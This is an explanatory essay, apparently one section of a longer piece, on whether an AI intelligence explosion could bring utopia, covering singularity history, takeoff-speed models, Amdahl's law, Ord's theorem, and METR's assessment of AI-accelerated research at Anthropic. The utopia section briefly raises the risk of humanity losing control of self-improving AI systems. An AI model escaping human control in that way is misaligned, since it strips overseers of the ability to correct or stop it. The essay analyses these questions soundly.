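# Could a technological singularity lead to utopia? What an intelligence explosion would need besides capable AI

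## What the singularity claim says, and what takeoff speed means

A technological singularity is a period in which machines smarter than people advance technology too fast for people to foresee or follow. Most writers now imagine it happening through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI progress by building better AI systems. Some thinkers expect such an explosion to end disease, poverty and drudgery. Sceptics answer that progress also depends on experiments, factories, adoption and politics, which do not speed up merely because machines think faster. Both sides use "singularity" and "takeoff" in several senses, and this causes much of their disagreement.

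### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea of runaway progress is older than the computer. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and a few years later he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) places Adams before the mathematician John von Neumann, who is usually credited with the idea and who spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history. Neither man seems to have been thinking of machines that design machines.

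That step came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

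Good had already linked the idea to human welfare in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Once people could teach a machine how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical successor, he expected science to advance explosively, with medicine making "giant strides every month". He also expected overpopulation once disease was gone and unemployment once robots did the work, and he thought the machines would have to suggest the political and economic remedies. He guessed the date would be 1978. An editor of the volume raised a doubt that sceptics still share, that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

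Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made "the Singularity" the common name for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued for speed by analogy with evolution. Natural selection works by trial and error on living animals, but humans can imagine what would happen, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He also thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, because automation brings a competitive advantage, and anyone who forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

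Vinge considered outcomes ranging from human extinction to a golden age with something close to immortality. Even the golden age worried him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to grow until it felt little kinship with the person it had once been.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds the confident version of the claim. As Fisher and Severini describe his view, each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially for a while and then levelling off. But each also builds on its predecessors, and the succession of ever-steeper S-curves adds up to steady exponential growth, which Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. He traces this growth back through brains and living cells to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. His view allows for a particular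 trend, such as the shrinking of transistors, to end, but it doesn't guarantee that the next S-curve will arrive on time. Critics have often accused him of religious argument.

Steady exponential growth would not produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. If a quantity x grows at a constant rate, dx/dt = kx, it becomes very large but stays finite at every date. If the growth rate itself rises with x, as in dx/dt = kx², then x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is the starting value, and x goes to infinity at t = 1/(kx₀). This is called hyperbolic growth. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, think that a loop in which AI speeds up AI research could in principle grow this way. They add that in natural systems friction usually slows growth long before infinity and bends the curve into an S, and that nobody knows where the bend will come for AI.

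In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the futurists George Dvorsky and Ramez Naam debated whether to keep using the word "singularity". Naam thought that smarter-than-human AI would change the world a lot, but that no graph would go to infinity. He also thought the word invites people to treat a singularity as the answer to everything from climate change to poverty. Dvorsky took it to mean a horizon past which people cannot predict, but he agreed to retire it. Naam is right that growth would not become infinite, but Vinge's claim was about what people could foresee, and it requires only very fast growth.

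### Faster minds and better minds

Much of the present vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom distinguished several forms of it, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that share the work.

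Faster thinking alone may not be enough, because physical processes would not speed up with it. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes a passage from Bostrom in which a digital copy of a human brain, sped up a million times, could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. At that speed, a chemical reaction that takes an hour would seem to the mind to last more than a century.

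Vinge had similarly distinguished "weak" superhumanity, which is merely fast, from "strong" superhumanity, and he doubted the value of the weak kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever have a human insight. The distinction affects how much an intelligence explosion could achieve outside the computer. The wait for each experiment feels longer to a faster mind, whereas a better mind might choose its experiments well enough to need fewer. A speed explosion, in which machines double their speed at ever shorter intervals without necessarily becoming cleverer, would produce only faster minds.

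### Measures of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed can mean how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or how quickly the world changes as a result. Bostrom meant the first. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* gives his ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one.

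His model of the process, as the notes *Superintelligence 6* present it, is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. Past a point that Bostrom called crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimization power grows with the system's own intelligence. Bostrom also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The note-writer did not think the argument held. A commenter on the same page gave a reason to doubt it: effort on many projects increases, but none of them comes to rival the rest of the world in producing what the project needs.

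Since ability is hard to measure, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed in 2018 to judge takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by recent standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a weaker version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so it would come first and change a good deal before the powerful version arrived.

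AI Impacts applied the test to estimates of world output since prehistory and found two apparent exceptions, in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One ran from 4000 to 3000 BC. The other, which is less certain because records are sparse, ran from 10,000 to 4000 BC and included the beginning of agriculture. Abrupt acceleration may therefore have precedents, though people had a thousand years to adjust to even the faster of these doublings.

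The two kinds of takeoff can happen at different speeds. Tom Davidson, who builds models of AI progress, calls them "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff" in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Ajeya Cotra, writing for Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring the second by the pace of progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into one calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields.

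According to Cotra, people who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve beyond recognition over some months while physical technology barely changes, and that centuries' worth of inventions will then follow within months or even days. People who expect a "slow" takeoff think the feedback loop will start only once machines also automate the physical work behind AI, but that the world will still become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think automating research will speed it up modestly, or only maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed. Cotra suspects that this disagreement now matters more than the older one about when human-level AI will arrive.

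### From better AI to better lives

The optimistic argument has five steps:

1. AI improves AI, each generation helping to build a more capable one.
2. Better AI speeds up science.
3. Science changes the physical world, through medicines, machines, energy and materials.
4. The gains reach people in general.
5. People live well with what they have gained.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the first step as a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce builds better AI. They estimate that once such systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such firms employ now. An explosion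 could then bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner than they would arrive at the present pace. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar forecast for medicine.

The best reason to take the chain seriously is that intelligence is an input to solving almost every problem. People need it to find a drug, design a reactor or work out why a harvest failed, and to improve the tools they use for such work. A cheap and plentiful supply would therefore help in nearly every field at once, to a degree no earlier invention has matched. Chan and colleagues illustrate this by imagining AI research with a tenth of its present researchers, in which case progress would probably slow dramatically.

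But research has other inputs, and a shortage of any of them can become a bottleneck that limits the overall pace, however fast the other steps become. Chan and colleagues think an explosion is possible, but they list many of these limits themselves. Each further advance in chips, farming or drugs takes more research than the last. Developing new AI methods takes compute, the computing power used to train AI, run it and test ideas for improving it. Data may run short, especially in fields such as biology where feedback is slow and costly. Tasks that machines still do badly, including any that depend on human insight, can hold up the tasks they do well. Some processes, such as a three-month training run, take a fixed amount of time. Factories and supply chains for special materials take years to set up. Firms and households adopt new tools at their own pace, which is one reason some expect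 AI to be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet. Politics and regulation determine what anyone may build and who benefits.

### Amdahl's law

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, put the general objection to Bostrom's picture, as *Superintelligence 6* reports: faster thought cannot speed up progress all that much, because progress will soon be waiting on slower processes. Computer engineers have a formula for how much is "all that much". It bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who in the 1960s was concerned with how little a machine gains from extra processors when part of its work must run in sequence. Let p be the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s the number of times faster that part becomes. Then

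overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The untouched part still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the faster part now takes p/s. However large s becomes, the total can never fall below 1 − p, so the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thought would shorten it to one year, making it 10 times as fast. If thinking takes up only five of the ten years, infinitely fast thought would make the project twice as fast.

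| Share of time spent thinking | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times the pace | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

*Superintelligence 6* gives an example of the same effect with a small speedup. If Google makes its search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company's next improvement arrives only about 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak would take a very long time to produce runaway growth. The law also limits how quickly one generation of AI can follow another. If every new generation needs a fresh three-month training run, faster thinking cannot reduce the time between generations to less than three months.

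An optimist can reply in two ways. First, a tenfold speedup would still fit a century of change into a decade, so the law rules out unlimited speedup but not an upheaval. Second, the formula assumes a fixed list of tasks. A more capable machine might shrink the slow part by dropping half the experiments, running the rest in parallel, or replacing some with simulations. How much it could do this, if at all, depends on the field. Proving a theorem requires no laboratory, for example, but testing a drug's effects over five years requires patients and takes five years.

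### What would count as utopia

Utopia here means a lasting state of society in which people are free from want and avoidable disease, keep a say in their lives, and live well by their own standards. A society could meet this definition without being perfect, but abundance alone would not be enough.

An intelligence explosion could happen without producing such a society. It might stall at the third step, since, as Genewein and colleagues point out, even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and nobody can be sure that one could cure ageing or restore the climate. The explosion might also succeed technically but go badly for people. Chan and colleagues warn that humanity could lose control of the systems, the case Good's proviso was meant to exclude, or that a state or company far ahead of its rivals could escape the checks on its power. If a state or company did escape those checks,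 disease might well disappear while most people lost their say in how society is run. Even if poverty ended and power were in safe hands, people would still have to find something worth doing, a problem Bostrom later wrote a book about.

Hope for a much better future does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Naam objected to the word "singularity" but called himself "wildly optimistic", citing falling poverty, the spread of mobile phones, safer cars, progress against disease and cheaper solar power.

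## Machines that keep doubling their own speed

The path from better AI to better lives starts with machines that improve machines, and the simplest version of that loop is a speed explosion. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and machines then take over the engineers' work. Once the machines are twice as fast, they complete the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. This model is simple enough to solve exactly, which lets us see which assumption produces the singularity.

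### The series that ends after four years

The American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from price. The cost of a given amount of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once artificial computer scientists equalled the human ones in capacity, twice as much work would go into better computers, so the cost would halve in two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would push the cost down faster still. In his equations, c is the size of the whole community of computer scientists (1 at the start), x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists:

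dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The constant A makes x double every four years while c stays at 1. For any positive R, c goes to infinity at a finite date. If a year's budget buys, at starting prices, as much capacity as the whole human community has, that date is a little under five years away. With a tenth of that budget the wait is about 11 years, and with a hundredth it is about 21 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

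Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Until then, it had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits.

The better-known version drops the money and counts only speed. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called it the "speed explosion" and quoted a 1996 formulation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years of work as the machines experience it. On the calendar, the doublings take

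2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years, nearly all of them at the end. After ten doublings, about a day and a half remains, and after twenty, about two minutes.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how far the result depends on generous assumptions. He assumed that computer speed V grows exponentially with the world's knowledge W, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. The solution, V = −1/t, goes to infinity at t = 0. He called the exponential link "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make older ones obsolete or dilute their effect, but weakening it made less difference than he expected. V = W² still produced a singularity, while V = W produced only ordinary exponential growth.

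Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, narrowed the gap further. The equation dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) goes to infinity at t = n, so an exponent of 2 gives a singularity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity eventually. Moravec did find some equations, such as dx/dt = x(1 + log x), that grow faster than exponentially without a singularity, but they occupy a very thin strip between exponential growth and a singularity.

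The equations of Solomonoff and Moravec make a singularity look hard to avoid once machines improve themselves at all, but they treat every improvement as if it helped the machines as soon as somebody thought of it.

### A step that thought cannot hasten

Engineers have to make a new chip as well as design it. Suppose the first round takes 18 months of design and 6 months of fabrication. Design time halves each round because the machines doing the work are twice as fast, but fabrication still takes 6 months.

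| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Time taken if the whole round halves | Time taken if fabrication stays at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 36 months | 39 months |
| 3 | 8 times | 42 months | 49.5 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 months | 65 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | just under 4 years | 8 years |
| 20 | about 1 million times | just under 4 years | 13 years |

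When fabrication is included, n doublings take 36(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + 6n months. The thinking always totals less than 36 months, but fabrication adds another six months every round. Infinitely many rounds would therefore never be finished, so there is no singularity.

Growth settles at one doubling every six months. That is four times the original pace, the maximum under Amdahl's law when thinking took three-quarters of the first round. Speed then quadruples every year, which is still very fast. The six-month figure is arbitrary. If fabrication took one day, the machines would end up doubling their speed every day, which would make the world hard to imagine but still would not produce a singularity.

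### Ord's theorem

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord turned this observation into a general result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He first explains why smooth equations usually work well for feedback. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the howl rises in steps of that length. People often can't hear steps that short, and a smooth curve describes the sound well enough. But in AI research a round of feedback can take months or years, and a model that ignores the steps gives wrong answers.

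Ord first counts rounds instead of years. Let Aₙ be the ability of the system after n rounds, and let f be the rule that gives the size of the next gain:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Mathematicians call this a difference equation. It cannot produce a singularity, however fast f grows, because after any number of rounds the system has made finitely many gains, each of finite size. If f(A) = A² and the system starts at 1, ability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and so on. The smooth version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time.

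He then puts the rounds on a calendar. The generation time Tₙ is how long the nth round takes, so the nth round ends at

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

and the system's ability on any date is whatever it had reached when the latest round finished. Ord calls the combination a *time-embedded difference equation*. His singularity theorem gives two conditions, and ability goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if both hold:

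- **The Zeno condition.** The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. (Zeno was the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes turn on fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.)
- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains in ability add up to infinity, so that the system eventually passes every level.

If the generation times have no finite total, the system completes only finitely many rounds by any given date, so its total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, the system can never improve by more than that total, even over infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, the system completes infinitely many rounds by a certain date, and its ability passes every level before then.

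Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing the other, and how quickly the rounds shrink matters far more than how much each one adds. Ord compares two imaginary loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies ability A by 2 to the power A, an extremely fast rate of gain. This loop never reaches a singularity, because its total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01, only slightly less time, and adds just 1/n to ability, yet this loop does reach a singularity.

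Any minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity. If each round takes at least six months, at most twenty fit into a decade. Growth can still be faster than exponential. With six-month rounds, the sequence above passes three million in two and a half years, and each round multiplies ability by more than the one before. Such growth was a curiosity in Moravec's equations, but in Ord's model it occurs whenever gains grow more than proportionally with ability and the generation time has a minimum.

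Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software it works through, take only seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes an AI capable and would soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months to have an effect, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. On the path he finds plausible, people set the pace at first. Growth then accelerates as automation shortens the rounds, settles into a fast but steady exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and levels off as ability nears some ceiling. The fabrication example follows the middle part of this path.

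Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which an improvement helps research only after a delay. If the feedback would turn each small gain into one R times as large in the next generation, extra money, compute or staff can bring growth in such gains close to R-fold per development cycle, but no higher. Developers can exceed that rate only by shortening the cycle.

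The theorem is about infinity, but as Ord himself points out, a takeoff could overwhelm society long before that. Even if AI only ran AI research at ten times the human pace, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress, which he considers dangerous. Solomonoff expected that within 11 years of machines matching the human scientific community, the community would be at least 100 times as large. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and large computers all arriving in a single year.

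Some quantities could go to infinity without doing any harm. If engineers measure an AI by the average time between its mistakes on one kind of task, that figure becomes infinite when the AI stops making mistakes, even though its success rate has only risen to 100%.

Observers also cannot recognise a singularity from a stretch of rapid growth. Ord gives the example of an ability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the curve would never reach infinity, though many would mistake it for the start of a hyperbola. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which almost nobody tracks.

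### Whether each machine can build a better one

The speed explosion meets the boundlessness condition because it assumes that every round doubles speed. It is much less certain that an intelligence explosion would meet it. Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent, and most of his paper is about the intelligence explosion.

Chalmers's argument puts two steps before Good's. First, people will build an AI at least as intelligent as themselves. Soon afterwards, they will extend the method to build one more intelligent than any person. Good's loop then leads to superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

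Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10% more intelligent than the one that built it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Greater speed would not help in the second case, because the gains fail Ord's boundlessness condition. The thesis has to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

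Chalmers supports this with the example of Alan Turing. He thinks the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance. He adds that even with diminishing returns, a modest rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people or the machines themselves may decide not to build the next system.

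Chalmers also distinguishes the ability that grows in an intelligence explosion from the abilities people care about. An AI that keeps getting better at programming will get better at science only if the two abilities go together. He finds such a link with programming more plausible for science than for happiness, though he allows that a great designer could at least create happy systems. This leaves a gap in the argument for utopia, because a runaway gain in design ability need not bring wisdom or the ability to make peace.

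Chalmers later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the scholars who commented on his paper had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He points out that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, whereas the thesis has to hold through many generations. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, and that it is not obvious Turing's machines could design anything. These criticisms succeed. One early success can't support a claim about dozens of later generations, although the claim could still be true.

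Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the strong claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which he thinks is probably false. The first is that the claim carries a heavy burden of proof, because very fast growth seldom lasts. He cites a famous 1960 model in which world population, growing hyperbolically, would become infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a fair warning against extending any curve to infinity. But Thorstad says that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration, and a tenfold acceleration of research that later levels off would not need the same extraordinary evidence.

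Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, survived only because the industry put in vastly more labour and money. Thorstad uses the same figures against Bostrom, who had cited Moore's law as an example of steady doubling from roughly constant effort. Defenders of an explosion can answer that AI would also supply vastly more labour, and more still each time it improved. Thorstad acknowledges that many of their models already include diminishing returns. Whether labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty depends on what economists call the returns to research effort,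 which no argument from first principles can determine.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. The fabrication example supports him if "explosion" means growth that accelerates without end, since one fixed step of six months prevented that. But growth still continued at four times its old pace.

Thorstad's most original objection is that faster hardware may not bring proportional gains in intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in each field. If intelligence works the same way, even exponential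 growth in intelligence would require hardware to improve faster than exponentially.

Ord's paper has a good answer for the two games. Their players are rated on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program whose rating rises in a straight line is improving its odds exponentially, and neither description is more correct than the other. Thorstad had also invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. The evaluation group METR now publishes one, the time horizon, which tracks the length of the professional computer tasks that AI can complete. But Ord cautions that even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability at tasks of that kind. The loop depends on how much a better system improves the next one or shortens the time it takes to build, and neither chess ratings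 nor task lengths measure that.

### Kelly's "thinkism"

Fabrication is one of many kinds of work that can go only as fast as physical processes allow. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly used the title word for the belief that such limits don't matter because intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario in which a newly superhuman AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design proteins a few hours later. It then orders some by email from commercial laboratories, and within two days it has the parts for a machine that builds nanotechnology. Kelly wrote that "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

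He attributed the mistake to "a confusion between intelligence and work". Nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the literature and thinking about it, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against the real cell, which runs at its normal speed.

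One reply is that better minds design better experiments. Suppose a disease has a thousand possible causes and every test takes six months. A researcher whose tests each rule out one cause might need to run 999 in a row, which would take almost 500 years. A cleverer researcher whose tests each rule out half of the remaining causes would need ten and would finish in five years, about a hundred times faster, with each test still taking six months. With enough laboratories, the first researcher could also run all the tests at once and finish in six months.

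Six months is still the minimum, though, and it limits the pace just as the fabrication step does. Real research also seldom offers tests that divide the possibilities so neatly, and biologists often don't know what the thousand possibilities are until an experiment gives an unexpected result. Ord takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion very seriously, but he agrees with Kelly that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and might be unable to predict chaotic systems at all.

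Kelly is persuasive about the pace of discovery in the first days and weeks, and he accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would. But he also tells readers they can relax, which doesn't follow. Even if immortality needs many generations of experiments on living organisms, the world could still see decades' worth of ordinary progress within a few years.

### Physical limits

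Even with no delays, the doubling would eventually have to stop. Chalmers accepts that under relativity and quantum mechanics, or in any universe with finite energy, neither speed nor intelligence can grow for ever. He doubts this helps the sceptic much, because it would be surprising if evolution had brought the human brain close to those limits.

Some limits are much nearer than that. Thorstad notes that the smallest features of the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that size quantum effects that engineers could once ignore get in the way. Packing transistors more tightly also pushes more energy through the same area until the chip overheats. The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann observed in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that the chip industry had never denied that Moore's law would meet physical limits. The law had held partly because manufacturers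 adopted it as a plan and spent enormous sums to keep to it, so in his view nobody could justifiably treat it as a law of nature and extend it indefinitely.

Ord distinguishes several limits that might stop an intelligence explosion. Even the best possible silicon chip may be far less powerful than other kinds of computer that physics allows, and a different kind of program might do far more with the same hardware than the best possible neural network. Training data may lack knowledge that nobody has written down. A civilisation that had used all the energy of its star would have to spread to other stars, and because nothing travels faster than light, the space within its reach could grow only with the cube of time, which is far slower than any exponential. An explosion could stall well below the highest possible intelligence, and Ord criticises writers who assume that it would produce something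 all-knowing.

A ceiling of this kind limits how fast machines can become, but has little effect on how soon they reach that speed. If the physical limit were a million times the starting speed, machines would reach it after twenty doublings. That would take two minutes less than four years in the pure speed explosion, and 13 years if every round included six months of fabrication.

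## AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI: how much AI has sped it up

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, so researchers can begin to measure the feedback loop that Good and Solomonoff imagined. Most of the evidence comes from the American companies Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. By some measures, progress at both has recently sped up. It is harder to establish how much of the speedup AI caused, because more chips, more money and better human ideas would also speed up research.

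### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

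METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a checkable answer, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace would not be surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equal to two and a half full-time staff had examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed employees about 15 times.

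Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

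Readers can therefore see how confident METR is but can't check most of its reasons. Full publication might not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### What the benchmark index measures

The published part of the case rests mainly on a benchmark index. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, much as an IQ score combines many puzzles. The method gives each model an ability C, and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the models' actual results in the formula

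expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared on one scale, as long as other models took both tests.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI. According to company figures quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, its best models gained about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic used internally in early 2026, scored 5.8 points above that trend, which is about five months of extra progress at the old rate. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the trend.

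METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the Anthropic-only figure could be the better guide to real ability.

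The overview *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that Mythos Preview's score is less certain because most benchmarks are too easy for it, and that the result depends on which benchmarks are included. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had also begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements. The index's scale also depends partly on its formula, so a ten-point gain at the top may not be as large as one lower down. Ord's point about chess ratings applies here too, and "twice as fast" is strictly true only in index points.

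The rate of progress on such an index can nearly double without AI helping with the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of progress and finds no acceleration in one of them, WeirdML, a programming test that allows five attempts per task and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at tasks of that kind.

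Research has the same mix of tasks that developers can train AI to do and tasks that they can't. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing. Even code that passes automatic tests may not be usable. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Doubled progress on well-specified tasks therefore probably overstates the speedup for research as a whole, though nobody has a good measure of progress on the other tasks.

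### The companies' own figures

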